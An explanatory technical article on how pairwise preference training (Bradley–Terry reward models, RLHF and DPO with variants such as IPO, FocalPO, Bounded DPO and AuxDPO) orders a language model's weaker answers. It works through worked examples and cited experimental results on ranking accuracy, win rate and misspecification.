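# How pairwise preference training orders a language model's weaker outputs

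## How comparisons between two answers become a ranking

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program draws one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Developers first train the model on a great deal of text, and most then adjust it with preference training. In preference training, people, or other models standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward the kind of answer they marked. Raters compare answers rather than grade them because consistent grading is difficult. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained marks on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as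 useful as such marks in synthetic tests.

Each judgement compares two answers, but training produces a ranking of every answer the model might give, including the poor ones. The labels can identify the best answer without settling the order of the poor ones, as an example with four answers shows.

### One prompt, four answers

For example, developers might sample four answers from a model to the prompt "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" Answer A explains that the Moon turns once on its axis per orbit, and that the Earth's gravity slowed its spin to that rate. Answer B mentions that the rotation and orbit take the same time but gives no cause. Answer C claims that the Moon does not rotate at all. Answer D describes the phases of the Moon and does not answer the question. These four answers form the candidate set, which is the set of answers that developers sample for one prompt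 and draw pairs from.

Four answers make six possible pairs, and research teams differ in how many of them they label. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and the model overfitted within a single pass when the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, so the team kept all the pairs from a prompt together. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier asked labelers to pick only the best of four answers. Picking A places it above B, C and D but leaves those three unordered. According to Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 labels.

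### Scores and the chance of winning

To turn labels into a ranking, most researchers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the two scores alone:

P(y beats z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))) = σ(r(y) − r(z))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(y) − r(z) is the margin. Suppose the true scores of A, B, C and D are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.

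| Pair | Margin | Chance that a rater prefers the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 3.0 | 95% |
| A and C | 2.5 | 92% |
| A and B | 2.0 | 88% |
| B and D | 1.0 | 73% |
| B and C | 0.5 | 62% |
| C and D | 0.5 | 62% |

A rater who sees the best answer next to the worst picks the best about 95% of the time. The split between the two weakest answers is 62% to 38%, which seems about right for a choice between a false explanation and an irrelevant one.

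Sun and colleagues explain that the randomness can come from raters' personal biases in judging the true scores. If the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. In practice, InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. That rate would correspond to a margin of about 1.6 if every pair had the same margin and every judgement were an independent draw from the formula. Ziegler and colleagues, choosing the best of four answers themselves, agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They cite pairs of similar answers as cases where there is no clear truth.

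The lowest scores are close together in this example, but they don't have to be. With scores of 3, 2.9, 1 and −4, the two best answers would be the hardest pair to order, because the difficulty depends on the gap between two scores rather than on how low they are.

### Training a reward model

Nobody knows the true scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is a network, usually a language model with a new final layer, that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. For each labelled pair, with w the preferred answer and l the other, training lowers the loss

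−log σ(r(w) − r(l))

averaged over the dataset. Say the network currently scores C at 0.2 and D at 0.4, and a labeler has preferred C. The margin is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80. A tie would give 0.69, and a margin of 3 in the right direction would give 0.05. Pairs in the wrong order therefore pull hard on the network, and pairs with a wide correct margin hardly pull at all.

With many labels, the loss also determines how wide the margin should be. If 62% of raters prefer C to D, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5, the true one. Leaving C and D tied raises the average loss only about 0.03 above that of the best possible fit, whereas leaving A and D tied raises it by about 0.50, some seventeen times as much. A training run that stops short of the optimum can therefore get the bottom pair wrong and still have a loss close to the lowest possible.

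This is still the standard method. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call Bradley–Terry the predominant approach, and new methods such as the one in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) start from the same loss.

Since only margins enter the formula, comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. Scores of 103, 101, 100.5 and 100 would fit every label as well as 3, 1, 0.5 and 0. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by a term depending only on the prompt. Developers therefore pick a zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that answers written by its labelers averaged zero, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance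 1.

A score of 0.5 alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good, and same-prompt comparisons don't determine whether 0.5 on one prompt is better than 0.5 on another. So "weak" has to be relative to the candidate set. A weak answer is one that ranks low, by the true standard, among the answers to the same prompt. Answer C is weak next to A and B, but the same answer would be the strong one in a set with three strings of gibberish.

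### From scores to a changed language model

A reward model only scores answers. To change what the language model produces, developers have traditionally used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Write q(y) for the probability of answer y under the reference model, the model from which preference training starts, and p(y) for its probability under the trained one. The training objective is to make

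average of r(y) − β · KL(p, q)

as large as possible, where the average runs over answers from the trained model. The KL divergence, KL(p, q), is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and the positive number β sets the price of parting. Ziegler and colleagues included this penalty partly because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on.

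The objective has an exact solution:

p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If training works perfectly, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. In a simple example, A, B, C and D are the only possible answers, β is 1, and the reference model gives D a high probability.

| Answer | True score | Reference probability | Probability after ideal training | β · log(p/q) |
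|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10% | 59% | 1.78 |
| B | 1 | 20% | 16% | −0.22 |
| C | 0.5 | 20% | 10% | −0.72 |
| D | 0 | 50% | 15% | −1.22 |

The best answer has gone from least probable to most probable. The worst answer, D, is still more probable than C.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to get the order right, since any increasing transformation of the true reward picks out the same best answer. Their argument holds for choosing among finished answers, but not for this objective, where the sizes of the margins determine how far each probability moves.

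Rafailov and colleagues saw that the solution can be run backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(p(y)/q(y)) + β · log Z

and the last term, being the same for every answer to the prompt, drops out of any margin. The remaining part can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(β · log(p(w)/q(w)) − β · log(p(l)/q(l)))

This method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training. The quantity β · log(p(y)/q(y)) is the implicit reward, which measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. In the last column of the table, each implicit reward is the true score minus 1.22, so the margins between answers are unchanged.

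### Three places to read an order

Answers can be ranked by a reward model's scores, by the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model, or by the probabilities that the language model gives them.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the first two can share the same data, loss and underlying network, and differ only in how the network's output becomes a reward. This difference still matters on new answers, because the implicit version relies more on the particular words and often does worse when an answer is paraphrased. Both are usually measured by reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct.

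Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the language model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report ranking accuracy below 60% in most of the preference-tuned models they tested. They consider it more practical than accuracy based on the model's implicit reward, because users get answers sampled from the model's probabilities. They don't propose it as a measure of how good a model is.

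In the Moon example, the implicit reward orders all six pairs correctly, for a reward accuracy of 100%. The probabilities order five correctly, all but C and D. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that, with DPO in general, a correct order by implicit reward does not guarantee a correct order by likelihood.

In Chen and colleagues' formula, the ratio p(w)/p(l) after ideal training equals the old ratio q(w)/q(l) times a factor that depends on how many raters prefer w. Under Bradley–Terry, that factor is exp(margin/β), so a wide margin can reverse an unfavorable starting ratio that a narrow one can't. In the table, D starts five times as probable as A and two and a half times as probable as C. A overtakes D at any β below about 1.86, while C overtakes D only when β is below about 0.55.

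Real answers have many tokens, so their starting ratios can be far more lopsided than this. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If the better answer is twenty tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of one half, the added length alone makes it about a million times less probable. With β at 0.1, a margin of 3 supplies a factor of around ten trillion, which easily makes up the difference, but a margin of 0.5 supplies a factor of only about 150, which is too little. Meng and colleagues avoid the length problem by using the average log probability per token. Chen and colleagues report results both ways but doubt how meaningful the averaged version is, since it is unclear how anyone would sample answers from it.

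Razin and colleagues trained a small language model to tell correct from incorrect Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward distinguished them with an accuracy of 0.993 on new networks, but the model failed to produce a single correct cycle when asked to generate them. Training had made correct cycles more probable than before, but their initial probability was close to zero. The experiment only compared right answers with wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether the model ranked the wrong ones in a sensible order.

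### How the order goes wrong

An ordering failure occurs when a learned score ranks a worse answer above a better one or leaves their order to chance. These failures have different causes, and more data fixes only some of them.

Sometimes developers haven't collected the comparisons needed to fix the order. If they compare only A with C and B with D, even unlimited labels will show only that A leads C by 2.5 and B leads D by 1. If 4 is added to the scores of both B and D, every label fits as well as before, but D, the worst answer of the four, now ranks above A. Fixing the order requires a comparison that links the two pairs, so it matters which pairs developers compare. In practice one network scores all answers to all prompts, and it extrapolates the order of a particular C and D from what it learned on other prompts. Sun and colleagues base their defence of reward modelling on this, and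 prove that with enough comparisons spread over the space of answers, the estimated rewards approach the true ones, up to a constant.

In other cases the right comparisons exist but are too noisy. A single label on C and D is correct 62% of the time, and a majority of five labels is correct 72% of the time. Matching the 95% accuracy of a single label on A and D takes a little over forty labels. Pukdee and colleagues state that an order is preserved as long as the error in the estimated margin is smaller than the margin. They tested this on sixteen artificial items by training on two sets of scores with the same order, one of them spaced evenly to make the smallest gap as large as possible. The evenly spaced scores were easier to learn, mostly when comparisons were few, and the advantage was largest among the pairs that had been closest together. They picked those pairs by margin, not rank,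 so the result applies to weak answers only where their scores are close.

The remaining failures persist even with unlimited data on every pair. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO can reverse a preference even when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't express every set of implicit rewards. When it can't express the true rewards, DPO fits the closest set it can, and which set is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Their proof uses a tiny constructed model, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how often it happens in large models.

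The Bradley–Terry assumption can also fail if no single scale of scores accounts for the raters' choices. When Pukdee and colleagues generated such choices, the average error in the predicted win chances was still 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points for choices that followed the model. They designed the test so that the best-fitting scores were the same in both cases, so it shows errors in the probabilities, not in the order.

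If the ranking is read from the model's probabilities, the reversal of C and D in the Moon example is also one of these lasting failures. It occurs because the reference model gives D a higher probability than C and training penalizes moving away from the reference model, so more labels would not remove it.

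## Whether trained models give better answers higher probability

In the Moon example, even ideal training left the worst answer more probable than the one ranked just above it. Real training stops short of the ideal, so researchers have to measure the order it produces, as Chen and colleagues did in 2024 for open models of up to about seven billion parameters. Those models are now old and small, but later papers still build on the results.

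### What the 2024 tests found

The team measured each model's ranking accuracy on 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets, using both raw and length-normalised (per-token) probabilities.

The main comparison used AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which four people voted on each pair. Four preference-tuned models (Zephyr 7B DPO, Tulu 2 7B DPO, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat) had ranking accuracies of 53 to 54% with length normalisation and 40 to 42% without it, where guessing would give 50%. Length probably explains much of the shortfall without normalisation, because raters usually prefer longer answers, which tend to have lower raw probabilities.

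The full results also include Zephyr before and after DPO, which allows a direct look at what preference training changed.

| Dataset | Normalised, before → after | Raw, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (test set) | 49.5% → 50.9% | 46.2% → 46.5% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test set) | 43.9% → 42.5% | 23.5% → 23.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | 54.5% → 54.3% | 41.5% → 42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 94.3% → 95.1% | 78.9% → 79.6% |
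| UltraFeedback (all four answers in order) | 2.7% → 3.5% | 1.5% → 1.8% |

No figure moved by more than 1.4 points. The one dataset with high accuracy had it before DPO began.

The last row comes closest to a test of a whole ranking. UltraFeedback has answers from four language models to each prompt, with preferences from GPT-4. Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the model's probabilities put all four answers in the right order. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so guessing would succeed about 4.2% of the time. All the models they tested succeeded between 1.2% and 3.5% of the time.

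Results below chance are odd. Length can't fully explain them, since the length-normalised figures are also below 4.2%. Tied ratings might explain part of the shortfall, because a model almost never gives two answers exactly equal probabilities, so a tie would count as an error.

The test doesn't show where the errors are, because a model that swaps the two worst answers fails just as one that reverses the whole list does. The low rates do rule out the possibility that models put the best answer first and order the other three at random, since such a model would get all four right one time in six, or about 17%. But a model that consistently reversed the bottom two would score zero even if it ordered the top two correctly.

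Neither the main results nor the appendix breaks accuracy down by rank. The paper is therefore evidence that trained models often don't give preferred answers higher probability, but only indirect evidence about how they order weak answers.

### How far ideal training could move a pair

To find out how much of this was unavoidable, Chen and colleagues worked out the ranking that perfect training would produce. Take a pair in which a share α of raters prefers w to l, and write m for the margin in implicit reward:

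m = β · [log(p(w)/p(l)) − log(q(w)/q(l))]

Averaged over raters, the DPO loss on the pair is

−α · log σ(m) − (1 − α) · log σ(−m)

This is lowest when σ(m) = α, which means that m = log(α/(1 − α)). Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

p(w)/p(l) = q(w)/q(l) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

Ideal RLHF has the same solution if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the reference model gives the worse answer the higher probability. Call the gap c = log(q(l)/q(w)), measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A gap of 1 nat means that the worse answer is about 2.7 times as probable. Ideal training overturns the gap only if

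c < (1/β) · log(α/(1 − α))

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the limits are as follows.

| Raters who prefer the better answer | Largest gap that ideal training overturns | The same gap as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 nats | 7 to 1 |
| 62% | 5 nats | 150 to 1 |
| 70% | 8.5 nats | 4,800 to 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 nats | 1 million to 1 |
| 95% | 30 nats | 10 trillion to 1 |

In the earlier example, the better answer is twenty tokens longer and the gap is 13.9 nats, which takes an 80% majority to overcome. A 70% majority can make up for only twelve of those tokens, and a 55% majority for two.

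This is a problem for weak answers when they are close in quality. In the Moon example, raters split 62 to 38 over C and D because the two differ little in quality. But two such answers can differ greatly in length and wording, and the reference gap depends on how they are written, so it can be wide even when the vote is close. The same limit applies to two excellent answers of nearly equal quality. The 2024 tests didn't measure whether weak pairs in real datasets have closer votes or wider gaps than strong pairs.

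The formula also assumes that training has access to the true share α, but most datasets record only one rater's choice or the majority's. If DPO treats a single vote as α = 1, the ideal ratio is infinite, so in principle training can overcome any reference gap. But for a close pair, where 55% of raters prefer w, a single label favours l 45% of the time, and training then pushes just as hard toward the wrong order.

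### How large the shortfall is

Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's four votes per pair to make a rough estimate of α. From this they calculated an idealised ranking accuracy, the accuracy a model would have after perfect training, for five values of β between 0.01 and 10. Without length normalisation, Zephyr's idealised accuracy ranged from 90% to 100%, with a median of 99%, while its observed accuracy was 42%. Across the four models, the gap between median idealised accuracy and observed accuracy ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

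Some of these ideal values are probably too high. Four unanimous votes counted as a 99.9% preference, which at β = 0.1 can overturn a gap of 69 nats. But if 84% of all raters preferred an answer, four of them would all choose it about half the time, and an 84% preference can overturn a gap of only about 17 nats.

The raw figures at high β are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Lowering β can only help the better answer, so the 90% must be for β = 10, where even a 99.9% preference no more than doubles the probability ratio. Zephyr's accuracy before DPO was about 42%. To reach 90%, almost half of all pairs would have had to start with the worse answer more probable, but by less than a factor of two. A single extra token with a probability of one half makes that much difference, so it seems unlikely that so many pairs were this close. An error in the calculated figures would change the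 size of the shortfall, but the observed accuracies would still be low.

### Why the loss can fall without changing the order

Chen and colleagues also tracked how models ranked a sample of 1,000 training pairs as training progressed. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, three times each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, which is where developers would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. Training had mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

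The DPO loss on one labelled pair shows why. Rewritten with the gap c, it is

−log σ(β · [log(p(w)/p(l)) + c])

The two answers are equally probable when the loss is −log σ(βc), so the better answer becomes more probable only once the loss falls below that value. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69 because the trained and reference models are identical at first. With β at 0.1, the loss must fall below 0.60 for a gap c of 2 nats, 0.31 for 10 nats, and about 0.007 for 50 nats.

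The DPO gradient from each pair also shrinks during training. It is proportional to σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 by the time a 50-nat gap closes, so the pair has about a seventy-fifth of its initial effect just before the order of the probabilities changes. The pair's implicit rewards have been in the right order since the first useful step, and the loss has no separate term for the order of the probabilities.

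Some gaps are far wider than 50 nats. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice on comparing services, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model's log-probability for the short reply is 458 nats higher. At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the trained model gave the preferred reply the higher probability.

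Pairs of poor answers can also be easy to flip. In one pair from the dataset, the user asks whether Austria is a good place for a vacation. One reply says "Possibly" and then confusingly offers to ask some questions, while the other just repeats the user's question. The gap was only 0.28 nats in the wrong direction, and Chen and colleagues list the pair as easy to flip. They found that the hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones, so length seems to matter more here than whether both answers are bad.

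Changing the loss doesn't necessarily remove the limit. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, trains the log-ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse answer's toward a value 1/(2τ) above the reference model's log-ratio, where τ is set in advance. If the worse answer's log-probability under the reference model is higher by more than 1/(2τ), the pair stays in the wrong order even after perfect training. With τ at 0.1, this happens to every pair with a gap above 5 nats.

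Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, responded by giving difficult pairs less weight in training. They multiply the DPO loss on each pair by p^γ, where p is here the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins and γ is 0.05. By this formula, the gradient from a pair shrinks by about 7% when p is 0.5 and by about 39% when p is 0.01. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 47.5% under DPO to 49.8%. Giving misranked pairs more weight did worse than ordinary DPO, but the comparison was uneven because that version used a much stronger reweighting, with an exponent of 1.

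The pairs that training failed to correct in the 2024 study were misranked by probability. Liu and colleagues describe the finding as a failure to correct the rankings that the implicit reward gave before training, but all implicit rewards are zero at that point, so they give no ranking. FocalPO gives less weight to pairs misranked by implicit reward, which is a different criterion from the one the 2024 study used.

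### Whether a better ranking means a better model

The FocalPO result suggests that misranked pairs might not matter much. Developers mostly evaluate a model by its win rate, the chance that a judge prefers its answer to a competitor's, and a model can rank a fixed list of answers well without writing good ones.

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate. They had Pythia 2.8B answer 500 training prompts at different stages of DPO and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Early in training, the two measures rose together. Later, as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still going down. In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference model's log-ratio in the loss by nine values from 0 to 2. The two measures moved together at values of 1.25 and above, where the reference model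 had a strong influence. The team speculates that widening the margins too far damages the ability to write fluent text that the model acquired before preference training.

Zhang and Ranganath, two of the same researchers, later made a more general case against ranking accuracy in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). They start from two conditions that any score for a language model should meet. If the model and its competitor each give one fixed answer, the score should rise with the chance that raters prefer the model's answer. The score should also weight prompts, answers and competing answers by how often they occur. They prove that the only scores that meet both conditions are win rate and versions of it that rescale the individual win chances. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it counts a pair fully even if the model would almost never produce either answer.

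In the Moon example, the order of the two worst answers has little effect on win rate. After ideal training with β at 1, the model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities of 59%, 16%, 10% and 15%, and its win rate against answers from the reference model is 72.9%. C and D are the only misordered pair. Swapping their probabilities raises ranking accuracy from five pairs in six to all six, but raises win rate only to 73.4%. Swapping the probabilities of A and B instead also changes the order of only one pair, but it lowers win rate to 60.5%.

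Swapping the probabilities of two answers changes the win rate by the difference between those probabilities times the difference between the answers' chances of winning. The change is therefore small when two weak answers are similar in quality, and smaller still when the model seldom produces either. But weak answers can differ in quality, and a model that still gives most of its probability to poor answers has more to gain from ranking them correctly.

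The proof matters most when choosing which model to release, since there is little reason to score a model on answers it never gives. It matters less when testing whether training taught the model which of two bad answers is worse, because win rate can hide a failure to learn this, as it does for C and D. Zhang and Ranganath also found that methods that optimise win rate directly do less well in practice than the theory suggests, because the optimisation is difficult.

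### Answers that training never included

The 2024 experiments tracked the order of the answers within training pairs. Most weak answers a model could give are not in those pairs, so their order depends on how training generalises. Razin and colleagues studied this generalisation by comparing DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary (explicit) reward model.

The implicit reward depends more on particular words than an explicit reward does because training changes the two differently. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Answers that mean the same thing tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the scores of the others. An implicit reward depends on token probabilities, which add up to one at each position. Making one word more probable therefore makes other words that would fit there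 less probable, including its synonyms. As a result, training on a good answer can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase, and training against a bad answer can raise the implicit reward of the same bad answer in other words.

Razin and colleagues produced an extreme form of this effect in a small experiment. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small language models to favour agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were only about 2% accurate. Accuracy that far below 50% means training had reversed the order of the paraphrases.

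The gap is smaller with more varied data. The team trained both types on UltraFeedback, starting from six models of one to eight billion parameters. On new examples from the same dataset, average reward accuracy was 75.2% for explicit models and 64.6% for implicit ones. When the answers were paraphrased or translated, the averages were 66.5% and 60.2%. Implicit models did better on mathematics and code, at 72.0% against 62.1%, and the team leaves the reason to future work.

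The researchers tested and rejected some other explanations. The gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they trained explicit models on every token's representation rather than only the finished answer's.

All of these accuracies are based on comparisons between a preferred answer and a rejected one. They aren't broken out for pairs of weak answers, and most reward model benchmarks have the same limitation. The mechanism should apply to weak answers as much as to good ones, so training could penalize a familiar version of a bad answer without penalizing the same answer in unfamiliar words. This is an inference from how the implicit reward works, and the experiments didn't test it separately.

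### What happens to the rejected answer

DPO can also lower its loss without making the preferred answer more probable. The loss depends on p(w)/p(l), the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, which also rises when the rejected answer becomes less probable. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss falls mainly through this decrease in p(l). The slope of the loss with respect to p(l) is proportional to 1/p(l), so a given reduction in p(l) lowers the loss more when p(l) is already small.

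Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, as in the paper. One update doubles the preferred answer's probability to 0.8 and leaves the rejected one's unchanged, for a ratio of 8. Another halves the preferred answer's probability to 0.2 and cuts the rejected one's to 0.01, for a ratio of 20. The second update has the lower loss (0.62 against 0.66 with β at 0.1), even though it makes the preferred answer less likely. It also raises the total probability of all other answers from 0.5 to 0.79.

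Cho and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real model. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a deliberately extreme setting. Under DPO, the probabilities of both answers fell, the rejected one's faster, so probability moved to answers that nobody had compared.

That matters for how the model orders its weakest outputs, because some of those answers may be worse than the rejected one. In a smaller test, the team gave an artificial model four possible answers to each of four prompts and labelled only one pair per prompt. DPO failed to suppress some of the unlabelled answers. The answers had no true quality, so the test doesn't show that worse answers overtook better ones. But if an unlabelled answer were worse than the rejected one, DPO could easily leave the two in the wrong order while fitting every label.

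The team's remedy, Bounded DPO, replaces p(l) in the loss with a mixture, λ · p(l) + (1 − λ) · q(l). With λ at 0.5, reducing p(l) to zero can only halve the mixture, so any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the preferred answer's probability. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the total score rose from 25.3 under DPO to 27.2 for the half-billion-parameter model, and from 72.7 to 74.3 for a seven-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single run, and IFEval doesn't test whether the model orders weak answers correctly.

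Cho and colleagues limit their theory to one pair of answers per prompt. With three or more answers, a single change to the model can affect several comparisons at once, as in the reversal that Gopalan and colleagues constructed.

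## Three answers that DPO cannot put in order

Gopalan and colleagues constructed their reversal with one prompt and three answers, so a reader can check it by hand. The example rules out several other causes of failure. The data covers every pair, the labels match the raters' true preferences exactly, and the reference model gives all three answers the same probability. The reversal happens only because the language model is too simple to express the true rewards.

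### One adjustable number

Answers 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Answer 2 is the best, and the weak answers are 1 and 3, with 3 the worst. The model's probabilities for the three answers are proportional to

e^θ, e^−θ and 1

and θ is the only number that training can change. The reference model has θ = 0, which gives each answer a probability of one third and a mean reward of 1.

Raising θ makes answer 1 more probable and answer 2 less probable. Answer 3 always stays between them, because the number 1 lies between e^θ and e^−θ for every θ. The correct order is 2, 1, 3, and no value of θ produces it. If θ is negative, the order is 2, 3, 1, which gets two of the three pairs right. If θ is positive, the order is 1, 3, 2, which gets only the pair of weak answers right. The model can therefore put the weak answers in the right order only by making the best answer the least probable.

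The implicit rewards have the same limitation. Since the reference probabilities are equal, ranking the answers by implicit reward always gives the same order as ranking them by probability.

### The closest rewards the model can express

Gopalan and colleagues describe what DPO does in this situation as a projection. With α again the share of raters who prefer the first answer of a pair, and m the margin in implicit reward, the average DPO loss on the pair splits into two parts:

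−α · log σ(m) − (1 − α) · log(1 − σ(m)) = H(α) + KL(α, σ(m))

H(α) measures how much the raters disagree with one another, and training can't change it. The second part is the KL divergence between the raters' split and the split that the model's margin implies:

KL(α, σ(m)) = α · log(α/σ(m)) + (1 − α) · log((1 − α)/(1 − σ(m)))

Minimising the DPO loss over a whole dataset therefore means minimising the sum, over all pairs, of

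(number of comparisons of the pair) × KL(α, σ(m))

among the implicit rewards that the model can express. It resembles finding the point on a line closest to a point off the line, except that the comparison counts determine what "closest" means.

If the model can express the true rewards, how often each pair appears doesn't matter, because a perfect fit makes every term zero. Even a small model can meet this condition. A model with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^2θ and 1 also has a single parameter, but it matches the true rewards exactly at θ = 1/β. DPO would find that value from any mixture of the three pairs.

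### Two sets of counts

Gopalan and colleagues ran DPO on the example with two sets of comparison counts. The first has 5 comparisons of answers 1 and 2, 5 of answers 2 and 3, and 50 of answers 1 and 3. The second has 10 for each pair. Their results match a β of 1.

| Pair, better answer first | True margin | Margin the model can express | Fit with counts 5, 5 and 50 | Fit with 10 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
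| 2 and 1 | 1 | −2βθ | −0.80 | 0.86 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −βθ | −0.40 | 0.43 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | βθ | 0.40 | −0.43 |

With the uneven counts, θ ends at 0.40 and the probabilities of answers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The mean reward falls from 1 before training to 0.895, so DPO has made the model worse. With even counts, θ ends at −0.43, the probabilities are 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the mean reward rises to 1.17.

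Gopalan and colleagues treat the second run as one in which DPO avoids the failure. DPO does put the best answer first in that run, but it gives answer 3, the worst, a probability of 0.31 and answer 1 only 0.21, so the two weak answers are in the wrong order. The run that lowered the mean reward ordered them correctly. Its data consisted mostly of comparisons between the two weak answers, and DPO fitted those while giving too little probability to the best answer.

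The result switches at a point set by how strongly each pair pulls on θ at the start of training. The pull per comparison is the distance between the raters' split and an even split, times the rate at which θ changes the margin. It is 0.46 for answers 1 and 2, 0.38 for answers 2 and 3, and 0.23 in the opposite direction for the two weak answers, 1 and 3. A comparison of the weak answers therefore has less effect on θ than a comparison of either other pair, but enough of them will outweigh the rest. With 5 comparisons of each other pair, 19 comparisons of the weak pair are enough to move θ the wrong way.

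With the uneven counts, the DPO variants IPO and DPOP also moved θ in the wrong direction, and both ended at θ = 0.10. DPOP adds a penalty for making preferred answers less likely. Both variants moved θ less than DPO did, so the mean reward fell only to 0.969, but they also made the best answer the least probable.

### How AuxDPO adds freedom

Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the mean reward in this way. Leaving the model unchanged gives a mean reward of 1 and a KL penalty of zero, so any solution that scores better must have a mean reward above 1. At β = 1, the RLHF objective is highest at θ ≈ −1, which gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.66 and 0.25 and a mean reward of 1.42. The weak answers are still reversed because the language model can't put all three answers in the right order, although the reward model used to train it does.

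Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to reach the RLHF solution without a separate reward model. During training, AuxDPO adds an offset δ(y) to the implicit reward of each answer and calculates the DPO loss from the sums. Training adjusts the offsets together with the model's parameters, and the finished model generates answers without them.

Unrestricted offsets could fit all the labels by themselves and leave the language model as it was. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that satisfy

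sum over y of q(y) · δ(y) · g(y) = 0

where q(y) is the reference probability and g(y) is the gradient of log p(y) at the reference model, meaning the rate at which each parameter changes that log-probability. Adding such offsets to the reward would make no difference to the direction in which RLHF first moves the parameters. They can absorb the part of the true reward that the model can't express, but not the part that it should learn.

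In the example, the gradients for answers 1, 2 and 3 are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires the first two offsets to be equal and lets the third take any value. With θ = −0.5 and offsets of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, the sums are 0, 1 and −1. These are the true rewards minus 1, so every margin is exactly right and the comparison counts no longer affect the result. With both sets of counts, AuxDPO ended at θ = −0.50, with probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30 and a mean reward of 1.20.

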